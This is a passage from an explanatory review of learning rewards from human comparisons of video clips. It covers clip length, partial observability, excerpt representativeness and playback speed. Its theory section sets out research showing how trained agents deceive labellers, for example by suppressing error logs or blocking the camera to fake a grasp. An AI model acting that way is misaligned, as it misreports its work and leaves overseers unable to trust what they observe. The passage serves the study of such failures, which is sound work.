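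Very short clips leave the labeller relying almost entirely on this guess. Long clips reduce its importance, but people can then compare fewer of them. If people watch $N$ steps in total and each clip lasts $L$ steps, there is time for only $N/2L$ pairs. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in estimating how well the agent performs is no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}{N\,(1-\gamma)^2}} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

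Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for every step of delay. As clips get longer, the first term, which comes from having too few comparisons, grows, while the second, which comes from the labeller's guess, shrinks.

The example limits below assume $\gamma = 0.99$, a million steps of footage, 95 percent confidence and guesses that can be 10 points off. An agent could earn at most 100 points in this example.

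| Steps per clip | Error from too few comparisons | Error from guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 290 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 6.1 |

The best clip length here is about 290 steps. With a tenth of the footage, it falls to about 135, because each lost comparison matters more when there is less footage. These are worst-case limits, so they are more useful for seeing the direction of the trade-off than for choosing a length.

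The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and that the clips are independent samples of the agent's behaviour. It does not assume that the labeller's errors average out. The limit would still hold if every guess were too high by $\nu$, so it covers a display that consistently makes the agent's prospects look better than they are, but not one that changes how people judge the events on screen.

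The guessing error shrinks only because of discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 83 percent of it remains after a 20-step clip, and with $\gamma = 0.999$, which the researchers used for a simulated swimmer, 98 percent remains. The analysis also holds $\nu$ constant across clip lengths, but someone who has watched a robot for longer may better predict what it will do next, or may forget how the clip began.

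The formula also leaves out the error in estimating the labeller's scores, because it treats them as known when the method has to infer them from votes. The method shows each pair to several labellers and inverts the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a 71 percent share for one clip becomes a difference of 0.9 points. With 50 votes, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.3. If the 71 percent came from playing one clip in slow motion, the calculation would give the same 0.9.

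Assmus and colleagues tested the trade-off on a simulated running robot, using clips of 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest. The best clip length rose with the budget, as the formula predicts. But the labellers were simulated, and instead of guessing the robot's later rewards, they were given the rewards it went on to collect in the same run. The test therefore supports the direction of the trade-off but doesn't measure how badly people guess.

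Other results suggest that the best length depends on the task. *LEMUR* (2026) reports some improvement from longer segments when the number of comparisons stays fixed, while *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found little difference between 25 and 200 steps on most of its walking tasks. The second paper suggests that a short clip may be enough because walking is repetitive. In a less repetitive task, such as laying a table, a short clip could easily miss the moment when the robot drops a plate.

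## Theory: what follows when labellers cannot see everything

The theory so far takes as given how much a display adds to a clip's score. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives this amount from what the labeller cannot see. Under partial observability, the labeller sees only part of what happened, perhaps because the robot's arm blocks the view, and has to guess the rest.

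### Believed return

Suppose the events in an attempt are $\sigma$ and the video of them is $O(\sigma)$. After watching the video, the labeller gives each possible course of events $\sigma'$ a probability $B(\sigma' \mid O(\sigma))$. If $G$ is the true return, the believed return is the average

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\sigma) = \sum_{\sigma'} B(\sigma' \mid O(\sigma))\, G(\sigma')$$

Two attempts that look the same on video have the same believed return, however different they really were.

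Lang and colleagues assume that labellers choose between clips by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the returns they believe the clips have instead of the true returns. In the notation used earlier, the display adds $b(\sigma) = G_{\text{obs}}(\sigma) - G(\sigma)$ to the true return. If the same events always produce the same video, a reward model trained on unlimited labels therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. Training then favours the agent with the highest average believed return.

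The simulated robot tasks of 2017 fit this setting because only the labeller depended on the video. A labeller's beliefs can be any probabilities, so the result covers both gullible and suspicious labellers.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each attempt, Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(\sigma) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\sigma) - G(\sigma)\big), \qquad E^-(\sigma) = \max\big(0,\; G(\sigma) - G_{\text{obs}}(\sigma)\big)$$

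Deceptive inflation and overjustification are defined by comparing the trained agent with the agent that has the highest true return, with both errors averaged over each agent's attempts. The trained agent shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average believed return are both higher than the best agent's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower.

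Deceptive inflation makes the labeller think too well of the agent, though the definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Overjustification is less obviously a problem, because the labeller ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving how much work got done, when 15 minutes would have been enough and the rest could have gone on planning.

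They prove that if the trained agent, which has the highest believed return, is not truly the best, and the truly best agent does not have the highest believed return, then the trained agent must show at least one of the two failures. For any attempt, $E^+ - E^-$ equals believed return minus true return, so the same holds for the averages. The trained agent has a higher believed return and a lower true return than the best agent, so this difference is larger for the trained agent. Its average overestimation must therefore be higher, or its average underestimation lower.

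### A log that hides errors

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The labeller sees only the log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and successfully installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent suppressed the error message (this extra penalty is a variable in the paper). If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the labeller can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or tried, failed and hid the error.

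Suppose the installation works half the time, and the labeller considers the two explanations for a silent log equally likely. Installing CUDA with normal logging is best, with an average return of 3.5 points, against 3 with errors suppressed and 1 for stopping after the driver. A logged failure lowers the return by 5 points and a hidden one by 6, but because the labeller only half believes in the hidden failure, it lowers the believed return by only 3. Suppressing errors therefore has an average believed return of 4.5, higher than the 3.5 for normal logging, so the trained agent suppresses them. This is deceptive inflation, and it persists until the labeller is more than 83 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

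More suspicion doesn't always help. If the installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point. But a labeller who is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping there at minus 4.4. Training then leads to overjustification, where the agent attempts the installation with full logging because that shows it isn't hiding anything, even though the true average is minus 2.5.

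When the chance of success is that low, no level of suspicion produces the right behaviour. Suppressing errors always looks better than stopping, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success is logged as a success.

### An invented camera example

The same calculation works for a camera. The numbers here are invented. A robot can try to pick up a ball in three ways, and a successful grasp is worth 1 point:

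- The visible grasp succeeds 50 percent of the time, and the labeller can see whether it did.
- The held hand stays between the camera and the ball and never grasps anything, but the labeller is 80 percent sure that it has.
- The hidden grasp is more efficient and succeeds 70 percent of the time, but the arm covers the ball, and the labeller is only 40 percent sure that it worked.

| | True return | Believed return | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
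|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible grasp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Held hand | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hidden grasp | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

Credit for hidden grasps is wrong in both directions because every attempt looks the same and gets 0.4 points. The 70 percent that succeed get 0.6 points too few, and the 30 percent that fail get 0.4 points too many.

When all three are available, training favours the held hand, which never picks up the ball. This happens because half of the visible attempts are misses, and labellers choose the held hand over a visible miss 69 percent of the time. They choose a visible success over the held hand only 55 percent of the time.

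The held hand is a clear case of deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because its underestimation error and true return are both lower than the hidden grasp's. That term seems odd here, since the robot has nothing to justify, so it is better to read both terms as descriptions of how the errors change than as separate kinds of behaviour.

If the held hand is removed, as OpenAI's team in effect did by adding depth cues, training favours the visible grasp, with a believed return of 0.5 against 0.4. The only remaining error is overjustification, as the robot gives up 20 successful grasps in every 100 for a grasp that labellers can see. An engineer would see the success rate rise from zero to 50 percent and might well stop there, because there is no sign in the labels that 70 percent was possible.

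### When labels can reveal the true return

If the engineer knows what labellers believe after each video, the software can take those beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues prove how far this helps. Suppose the labels are unlimited, the labellers follow the model and the software knows $B$ exactly. The labels then determine the true return up to a constant and any change $G'$ that is a sum of rewards for individual states and satisfies

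$$\sum_{\sigma'} B(\sigma' \mid o)\, G'(\sigma') = 0 \quad \text{for every video } o$$

A change to the return can raise the value of some explanations of a video and lower the value of others while leaving the labeller's average over them the same. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity. The labels determine the true return, up to a constant, only if this set contains nothing but zero.

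In the camera example, suppose the engineer knows that labellers give a hidden attempt a 40 percent chance of success, and the labels place a hidden attempt 0.4 points above a visible miss. If a hidden miss is as bad as a visible one, a hidden success must be worth 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 point more than a miss. A reward model with contact data can then score each hidden attempt correctly, and training favours the hidden grasp.

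Without the assumption about misses, other answers fit equally well. A hidden success could be worth −0.5 and a hidden miss 1, since 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1 is also 0.4. That reward would train an agent to miss. So the engineer needs to know the labellers' beliefs and some relation between the values of hidden and visible events.

The CUDA example has a similar gap. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the labels can't show whether the labeller minds suppression when installation succeeds. In the paper's other log example, about installing NumPy, knowing the labeller's beliefs is enough. One log has two explanations, but the value of one of them follows from three other logs that have only one explanation each.

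Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four settings, two from each example, using a simulated labeller and giving the software its exact beliefs. Standard training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the labeller's beliefs produced it in three of the four settings. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain. In the fourth setting, the agent still suppressed errors.

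Nobody will know real labellers' beliefs exactly, but the paper proves that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred return that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality can be large, though. In the camera example, an engineer who assumed a belief of 50 percent instead of 40 would value a hidden success at 0.8 points and the hidden grasp at 0.56, which is still higher than the visible grasp. With an assumed belief of 60 percent, the hidden grasp would fall to 0.47, below the visible one.

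When ambiguity remains, a correction can make behaviour worse. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the returns that fit the labels lead to worse behaviour than making no correction.

In some cases, standard training teaches the agent the wrong behaviour whatever scores the labeller gives. Suppose two grasps look identical on camera, and so get the same score, but the better one occasionally ends in a visible drop. If the shared score is higher than the score for a drop, the agent picks the worse grasp, because that grasp never ends in a visible drop. If the shared score is lower, the agent learns to drop things.

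### Simpler models of belief

A labeller who watches a robot for ten seconds doesn't assign a probability to every possible sequence of joint positions. Lang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their paper. Lang and Forré (2025) later address it in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* by assuming that people think in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand". Each feature has a value to the labeller, who judges a video by adding up these values, weighted by how strongly each feature seems to be present.

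If the labeller can value any feature in any way, recovering the true reward requires the true features of every possible attempt to be weighted sums of the features that the labeller believes are present in the videos shown. The labeller must therefore sometimes notice each feature that ever occurs. In one of the paper's examples, a person reviews four pieces of code and misses the only security flaw. The labels then fit the true reward and a reward that favours security flaws equally well. If the software knows what the reviewer noticed, adding a fifth piece with a flaw that the reviewer spots solves the problem, even though the reviewer still misses the first flaw. For a robot, this suggests that a few clips that clearly show a failed grasp could help a lot.

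Lang and Forré also show that the engineer can use a more general belief model than the true one, as long as it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They illustrate this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The labeller watches from below and can't see how far up the hand or the button is. If the software allows a different reward for every arrangement, ambiguity remains, because it could reward pressing in one arrangement and penalise it in the mirror image. The ambiguity disappears if the software assumes that only pressing can earn a reward and that the labeller doesn't care which way round the scene is.

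For practical use, Lang and Forré propose letting a large AI model supply the features. Where a video merely omits information, the engineer would fit the reward using only the video the labeller saw, then apply it to the full record of each attempt. This changes the usual procedure attractively little, but they present the idea as preliminary and did not test it. It also requires the AI model to have the same uncertainties as the labeller. If the model could detect from the shadows that the hand was hovering, it would not make the labeller's mistake, and the fitted reward would wrongly credit hovering.

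Two related papers study other kinds of missing information. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people's beliefs about what will happen after a clip ends and tries to separate those beliefs from their goals. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study software that learns the reward while inferring a hidden state from an imperfect model of how the world changes. More labels reduce the error from having few comparisons but not the error from the imperfect model. They also prove a limit on how much the model's errors can build up. If $\alpha$, which measures how slowly the effect of old mistakes fades, is below 1, the average error in the software's beliefs is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times a bound on the error added in a single step. This limit is twice the single-step bound for $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten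 times for $\alpha = 0.9$.

### Do labellers reason this way?

The main objection is that real labellers may not weigh probabilities the way labellers in the model do. Someone who is 80 percent sure that a grasp happened may count it as a grasp, or may refuse to give credit for anything out of sight. Lang and colleagues accept that their assumption is unrealistic, but regard it as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

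The camera example gives some idea of how much depends on it:

| How labellers judge a blocked view | Chosen from all three | Chosen without the held hand |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh it by probability | Held hand | Visible grasp |
| Treat the likelier outcome as certain | Held hand | Visible grasp |
| Give credit only for what they see | Visible grasp | Visible grasp |
| Know how often each method works | Hidden grasp | Hidden grasp |

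The third kind of labeller avoids the false grasp, so departures from the model don't always make things worse. But these labellers still miss the best grasp, which only the last kind gets right. Lang and colleagues prove in general that a labeller who knows exactly how the agent behaves, and reasons perfectly, gives each agent the right score on average. Such a labeller wouldn't need to watch the video. They call this case unrealistic, and it would leave little reason to collect labels.

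The objection seems to me much stronger against the recovery results than against the prediction of failure. If labellers consistently score a blocked view between a miss and a grasp, their scoring is equivalent to some belief about whether the grasp succeeded, so training will still favour whatever looks best. Recovering the true return is harder, because the engineer has to know what that belief is.

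That belief may also change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found in a human study that people's preferences depend on how capable they think the agent is, and that simple priming can shift those preferences by a statistically significant amount.

Dandekar and colleagues also explain why the labeller's expectations of the agent matter even when nothing is out of view. Suppose one car takes a short road along a cliff edge and another takes a longer road inland. A labeller who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, but a car that learns from this label and drives slightly less than perfectly may go over the edge. They therefore replace the best possible behaviour in the regret model with the behaviour the labeller expects from the agent.

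Another response is to change how labellers judge instead of modelling it. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the researchers taught participants to calculate a clip's return or regret and showed them information about that measure while they chose. This requires the true reward, which an engineer collecting labels for a new task doesn't have.

For blocked views, the study by Dandekar and colleagues suggests that the 40 percent belief in the camera example could depend on what labellers have heard about the robot as well as on the video. An engineer might therefore have to measure it again whenever the labellers, their instructions or the robot changed.

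## Experiments on clip length

Most of the direct evidence on clip length comes from a few remarks in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They found that, with human labellers, comparing longer clips was more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. A pair of long clips improved the reward model more than a pair of short ones, but the same footage would have helped more if it had been cut into several shorter pairs. They gave no figures for either effect.

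Christiano and colleagues also timed their labellers. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips their answering time grew roughly linearly with length. Shortening a clip therefore saves time only down to a certain length, which the team tried to use. Their clips lasted one to two seconds. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that showed people whole attempts, in less than ten times as much human time. This is a good argument for short clips if labelling time is scarce, but these results don't measure how often people misjudge clips that short.

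Slower kinds of labelling follow a similar pattern. In *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators who marked faults in generated robot videos took five to six times as long on a one-minute clip as on a ten-second one.

The 2017 paper also reports that single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks. That experiment used synthetic labels, which software produced by choosing the segment with the higher true reward. Clip length doesn't affect the accuracy of such labels, so the result shows that a comparison of single frames carries less information. The experiment didn't test how well people judge single frames.

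In the Atari game Qbert, an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, while an agent trained on synthetic labels eventually performed almost as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may confuse people. This is plausible, because the software that produced the synthetic labels compared clips of the same length. But they trained only one Qbert agent on human labels, and they mention other problems that affected the Atari labels generally, such as contractors who disagreed with each other or worked at an uneven pace. A second group of labellers watching longer Qbert clips would have helped show whether clip length was the cause.

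### Recent studies mostly fix the length

The obvious experiment is to cut short and long clips from the same attempts, randomly assign each labeller to one length, and compare their choices. Recent work on preference learning comes close but has not run this experiment.

*STAIR* (2025) used one-second clips in one experiment and two-second clips in another. The researchers labelled the clips themselves. They chose the better clip in the first experiment but judged whether two clips came from the same stage of a task in the second, so the results don't isolate the effect of length. Every clip in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* covered three moves, unless the game ended sooner.

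*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used clips of up to 200 steps, on the grounds that 50 steps were too few for people to assess a simulated arm or hopper. This was a reason for a design choice, not an experimental result. Clips ended early if the robot failed, so longer clips typically showed better behaviour, and a participant could have learned to rate clips by length alone. That shortcut would work for a hopper that falls over, but it would penalise a robot that finishes laying the table early.

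*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) varied clip length, but only after people had given their labels. People first compared whole drives in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, each lasting between 2,040 and 12,407 time steps. The researchers then measured how well a reward function's scores matched 118 of those preferences when it scored only an excerpt of each drive. Excerpts of 500 steps or more gave results comparable to the full drives, although 500 steps is only 4 percent of the longest drive. The preferences concerned aggressive and timid driving, which probably shows throughout a drive, whereas a short excerpt would be much more likely to miss a single crash.

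In *ManimCode* (2026), one annotator compared 98 pairs of educational animations and showed no detectable preference for the longer ones. The annotator had been told that a longer video is not better by itself, so the result may only show that one careful person followed instructions.

### A controlled experiment on picture quality

The closest controlled experiment with human viewers comes from research on video compression. In *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016) asked 24 postgraduate students to rate the picture quality of four videos. Each video was shown at five levels of distortion and, at each level, in five lengths between 1.5 and 10 seconds.

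Rating accuracy rose linearly as the videos lengthened from 1.5 to 7 seconds. Ratings of the 1.5-second videos were significantly less accurate than those of the 5-, 7- or 10-second videos. The researchers recommend 5 seconds, because the extra ratings that people can give in the same time outweigh the small loss of accuracy.

A length of 1.5 seconds is in the middle of the range that Christiano and colleagues used. But the students were judging blur and compression in videos whose content changed little from start to end, so extra seconds mainly gave them more time to look. With a robot, extra seconds also show new events, so the benefit could continue well beyond seven seconds. It could also stop sooner if the labeller only has to see which hopper moved further.

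Viewers may judge very long clips more leniently. Mercer Moss and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which viewers gave higher quality ratings to videos of one to four minutes than to videos of 10 to 30 seconds. The researchers who ran it suggested that people get absorbed in a long video and become less critical. This leniency should largely cancel out when both clips in a pair are equally long, but it could determine the label when one is much longer than the other.

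A clip's length can cause problems besides unreliable judgment. An excerpt may not represent the whole attempt, so a labeller can judge the excerpt correctly and still be wrong about the robot. Labellers may also put too much weight on how the clip ends. Longer excerpts should be more representative, but they also give labellers more to forget before the ending.

### Judging a whole from an excerpt

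Psychologists call a short excerpt of someone's behaviour, typically under five minutes, a thin slice. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results on how well thin slices predict outcomes such as patients' satisfaction or a teacher's effectiveness, and found an overall correlation of 0.39.

This can be turned into something closer to a preference label. If ratings and outcomes both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$, then the better-rated of two people also has the better outcome with probability

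$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.39$, this is 63 percent, which is clearly better than guessing but would be a poor result for someone comparing two robots.

Ambady and Rosenthal also found that predictions based on less than half a minute did not differ significantly from predictions based on four or five minutes. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, point out that this is a weak test of length. The short and long excerpts came from different studies, with different people and outcomes, and those differences could hide an effect of length.

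Later researchers compared clip lengths within the same study. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* reports on six behaviours, such as smiling and nodding, in five-minute videos. Behaviour in one minute predicted other measures somewhat less well than behaviour in the full five, but the first two minutes did almost as well for five of the six behaviours. The effect of clip length also depends on what people are judging. Murphy and Hall describe one study in which people judged extraversion, but not neuroticism, more accurately as clips lengthened from five seconds to five minutes. In another, on psychopathy in criminal offenders, the shortest clips gave the most accurate judgments on one measure.

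None of this shows that the excerpt resembles the rest of the recording. A person's smile may predict how much others like them even if they smile only once. Burgess, Costantini and colleagues (2023) tested the resemblance directly in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Thin Slice Sampling for Parent–Infant Interactions*. They counted behaviours such as touching, looking and changing posture in five-minute recordings of parents with infants, then correlated the counts from each excerpt with those from the full five minutes.

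The correlations are high partly because each excerpt is part of the recording it is compared with. Even if the five minutes were uncorrelated and varied equally, an excerpt of $k$ minutes would have a correlation of $\sqrt{k/5}$ with the total. The last column of the table gives this baseline.

| Excerpt | Average correlation | Range | If the minutes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.81 | 0.00 to 0.99 | 0.45 |
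| 2 minutes | 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 3 minutes | 0.94 | 0.66 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 4 minutes | 0.97 | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.89 |

So on average, one minute carries a lot of information about the other four. Much of the later improvement comes simply from including more of the recording. There were also some complete failures. In the fourth minute, the correlation for fathers' changes of posture, which were rare, was 0.00.

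Where the excerpt comes from also matters. Mothers in the Cardiff group averaged 14.7 right-hand touches in the first minute and 9.9 in the fifth, so an excerpt from the start would make them look more active than they were. In a comparison of four studies that Murphy and Hall review, excerpts from the middle of a conversation generally represented it better than those from the beginning or end. Murphy, Ruben and colleagues (2025), in *How Long?*, skipped the first minute in all five of their data sets.

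Several short excerpts can do better than one. If two excerpts from the same recording have a correlation of $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula, which Murphy and Hall recommend for planning, estimates the reliability of $k$ excerpts combined:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Four excerpts reach 0.86 when $r = 0.6$, but only 0.31 when $r = 0.1$. The method therefore works badly for behaviour that changes a lot from one minute to the next, as speaking time did in the studies that Murphy and Hall review.

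Short excerpts are least reliable for measuring how one event depends on another. James, Wadnerkar and colleagues (2012), in *Thin Slice Sampling of Video Footage for Mother/Child Interaction*, coded 18 minutes from each of seven play sessions between mothers and their deaf children. They measured whether a mother was more likely than usual to look or speak within three seconds of her child doing so. In all seven sessions, some excerpts of three or six minutes showed the opposite relationship from the full 18 minutes for at least one pair of behaviours. Nine-minute excerpts matched the full 18 minutes closely, especially those from the first half.

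The reason is probably that these measures depend on two behaviours occurring together, which may happen rarely or never in a short excerpt. In some excerpts it never happened, so the researchers couldn't calculate the measure. Someone who wants to know whether a robot slows down when a person approaches would have the same difficulty, because a short clip may contain only one approach.

How much clip length matters depends on what the labels are for. Suppose a robot drops a plate once in every one-minute attempt. A two-second clip cut at random has about a 3 percent chance of showing the drop, so a study that grades robots by a few such clips would probably miss it. Short clips are less of a problem for training a reward model, which only has to score what is in each clip. If labellers see enough clips, some will show a dropped plate, and the model will learn to penalise it. The model can't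 learn this from the clips if someone removes the drops before the labellers see the footage.

### Edited and full-length surgical videos

Surgeons often submit shortened videos of their operations for assessment, so surgery is a useful setting for testing how editing affects ratings. In *Development and validation of GLVS (Generic Laparoscopic Video Scoring System)*, Khazali, Bachi and colleagues (2023) compared full recordings of 17 keyhole operations (median length about 31 minutes) with four-minute versions that the surgeons had edited themselves for an exam. Two experts scored every video twice on a scale from 0 to 100.

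| Average score | Full video | Edited video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, first round | 62.8 | 72.7 | +9.9 |
| First expert, second round | 68.3 | 73.2 | +4.9 |
| Second expert, first round | 55.2 | 65.1 | +9.9 |
| Second expert, second round | 55.6 | 63.4 | +7.8 |

Khazali and colleagues found none of these differences statistically significant and concluded that edited videos reflect a surgeon's overall skill. They accepted that surgeons probably cut out mistakes and risky movements, but thought an experienced judge could assess skill despite these cuts.

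I find the table less reassuring than they do. The edited version scored higher in all four comparisons, by 8 points on average, as one would expect if surgeons had removed their mistakes. With only 17 operations, a difference this size can easily fail to reach significance. Three of the four tests also treated the edited and full videos as unrelated sets, even though they show the same operations, which makes a consistent difference harder to detect.

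If editing raised every surgeon's score by the same amount, their ranking would not change. But the increase may not be equal, because a clumsy surgeon's video has more footage to cut than a careful one's. The experts' pooled scores for the two versions agreed well, with a coefficient of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the first round, however, each expert's own scores for the two versions agreed poorly, at 0.40 and 0.37.

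The study gives mixed evidence on whether shorter videos make judges more consistent. In the first round, the two experts agreed much better on the edited videos (0.65) than on the full ones (−0.24). In the second, they agreed better on the full videos (0.61) than on the edited ones (0.38). The experts could also fast-forward through the full videos, so the comparison mixes the effects of length and speed. They spent 139 and 93 minutes on almost ten hours of footage, so they may well have focused on different parts.

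Khazali and colleagues acknowledge two earlier studies, by Scott and colleagues in 2000 and Datta and colleagues in 2006, that found poor correlation between edited videos and either live assessment or full-length videos. Live assessment differs from edited video in more than length, so length may not explain all of the disagreement. The surgical trial in *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions* excluded one of the 64 videos it collected because someone had edited it extensively before submission.

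Cutting every video at the same point prevents people from choosing flattering moments, but it can still leave out important footage. *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) showed raters only the first five minutes of simulated operations that lasted up to 43 minutes. The 149 lay raters mostly couldn't distinguish novices from experienced surgeons. They said they would trust the surgeon to operate on them for 49 percent of the novices' videos and 52 percent of the experienced surgeons' videos.

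Two expert raters could tell novices from experienced surgeons from the same five-minute excerpts, so the excerpts contained some evidence of skill. Olsen and colleagues think shortening the videos may have made it harder for the experts to rate accurately, although an earlier study had found good agreement between experts on videos cut in a similar way. Nobody rated the full videos, so the experiment can't show how much the shortening contributed to the lay raters' failure.

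*PlaylistEval* (2026) used an AI model to pick out the key moments in very long videos, so that people could compare two written answers to a question about a video without watching all of it. Three people judged each pair of answers, but all three relied on the model's choice of moments.

### The weight of the ending

A labeller who watches a whole clip may still remember some parts better than others. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) describes an experiment by Fredrickson and Kahneman in which people watched short films without a plot, ranging from pleasant (penguins at play) to very unpleasant (an amputation). Each film had a short version and a version three times as long, and each person saw the short version of some films and the long version of others. They rated their feelings continuously during each film and gave an overall rating at the end.

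A weighted average of the most intense moment and the final moment predicted the overall ratings well. Length made no independent difference, so an unpleasant film that lasted three times as long was not remembered as clearly worse. Psychologists call the first finding the peak-end rule and the second duration neglect. If $q_t$ is the rating at moment $t$ and the film ends at $T$, the rule is

$$\text{overall rating} = w\, q_{\text{peak}} + (1-w)\, q_T$$

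where $w$ is a number between 0 and 1.

A labeller who followed the peak-end rule would sometimes choose the clip with the lower average quality. Suppose a robot's work deserves 6 out of 10 in every second of one ten-second clip. In another, it deserves 3 for the first eight seconds, 9 for the ninth and 7 for the last. The first clip has the higher average, 6 against 4, but the rule, with equal weights for the peak and the end, gives the first clip 6 and the second 8.

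The peak-end rule has good support. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found that the effect was large and held across the conditions they examined. It was stronger than the effects of duration, the beginning, or the low point. But this research concerns how people remember their own experiences, whereas a labeller is comparing two robots and can often replay the clip.

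Research on television pictures is closer to labelling, because viewers judge the video rather than their own feelings. *Recency effect in the subjective assessment of digitally-coded television pictures* (Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues, 1995) noted that the standard test, which uses ten-second videos, is poorly suited to quality that varies over time. In experiments with 30-second videos, Aldridge found that moving the same flaw from the first ten seconds to the last ten typically changed the rating by about half a point on a five-point scale. *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) extended the idea of duration neglect to flaws in television pictures.

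Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, modelled overall ratings of segments lasting from 10 seconds to three minutes. The weight of each moment falls exponentially with its distance from the end. Simulated "myopic" labellers in preference learning weight moments in the same way. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), step $t$ of an $L$-step segment gets the weight $\gamma^{L-t}$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. In a 50-step segment, the first step counts 61 percent as much as the last if $\gamma = 0.99$, but only 0.6 percent as much if $\gamma = 0.9$. The paper takes this design from an earlier benchmark, so the weighting is assumed rather than measured from labellers.

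Some researchers already build the peak-end rule into their methods. *PREFAB* (2026) uses it to choose which moments people should label when recording their own emotions. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) considers the hypothesis that people step in to correct a robot after its behaviour has seemed to peak and then get worse. We can't infer from either idea how much weight labellers give to the end of a robot clip. Measuring that would require an experiment that moves the same mistake to different points in the clip.

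Giving extra weight to the ending can be reasonable, because the end of a clip shows what situation the robot is in, which also mattered to the people who labelled the delivery game. A labeller who marks a robot down because a cup is about to fall when the clip ends is making a sensible prediction. It is harder to defend marking the robot down more for a scratch in the last second than for an identical scratch in the first.

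How much this habit of giving extra weight to the end of a clip distorts the learned reward depends on how the team cuts its clips. With random cuts, any moment of the task can come last, so the extra weight falls on different behaviour each time and mostly adds noise. If every clip shows a whole attempt, the extra weight always falls on the final stage. Raters would then repeatedly overrate a robot that lays the table roughly but sets down the last fork with care.

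## Experiments on playback speed

A 12-second clip can show 12 seconds of behaviour, or three seconds of behaviour played at quarter speed. In general,

$$\text{viewing time} = \frac{\text{duration of the event shown}}{\text{playback speed}}$$

A slowed clip must either run longer or leave out part of the event. Either change could affect people's judgments by itself, which makes the effect of speed hard to separate from the effect of length.

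No published experiment seems to have varied playback speed for people giving preference labels. Psychologists have varied it for people judging crimes and football fouls, mostly to test whether slow motion makes an act look more deliberate.

### A shooting and a tackle

Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse reported the slow-motion intentionality bias in 2016. In four experiments, 1,610 participants watched a violent act at normal speed or in slow motion and then judged the person who committed it. Three of the experiments used surveillance footage of a murder during a robbery, according to the University of Virginia's *Study: video evidence may be misleading*. People who watched it in slow motion were more likely to think the gunman acted intentionally rather than by reflex.

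The other experiment used a banned helmet-to-helmet tackle from an American football game. People who watched it in slow motion thought the tackler was trying harder to hit the other player's helmet, had more of a plan to do it and had more opportunity to avoid it, according to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*.

The study's best-known figure comes from simulated juries. The researchers used the participants' answers to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016). At normal speed, 39 of the simulated juries were unanimous for conviction before any deliberation, compared with 150 in slow motion.

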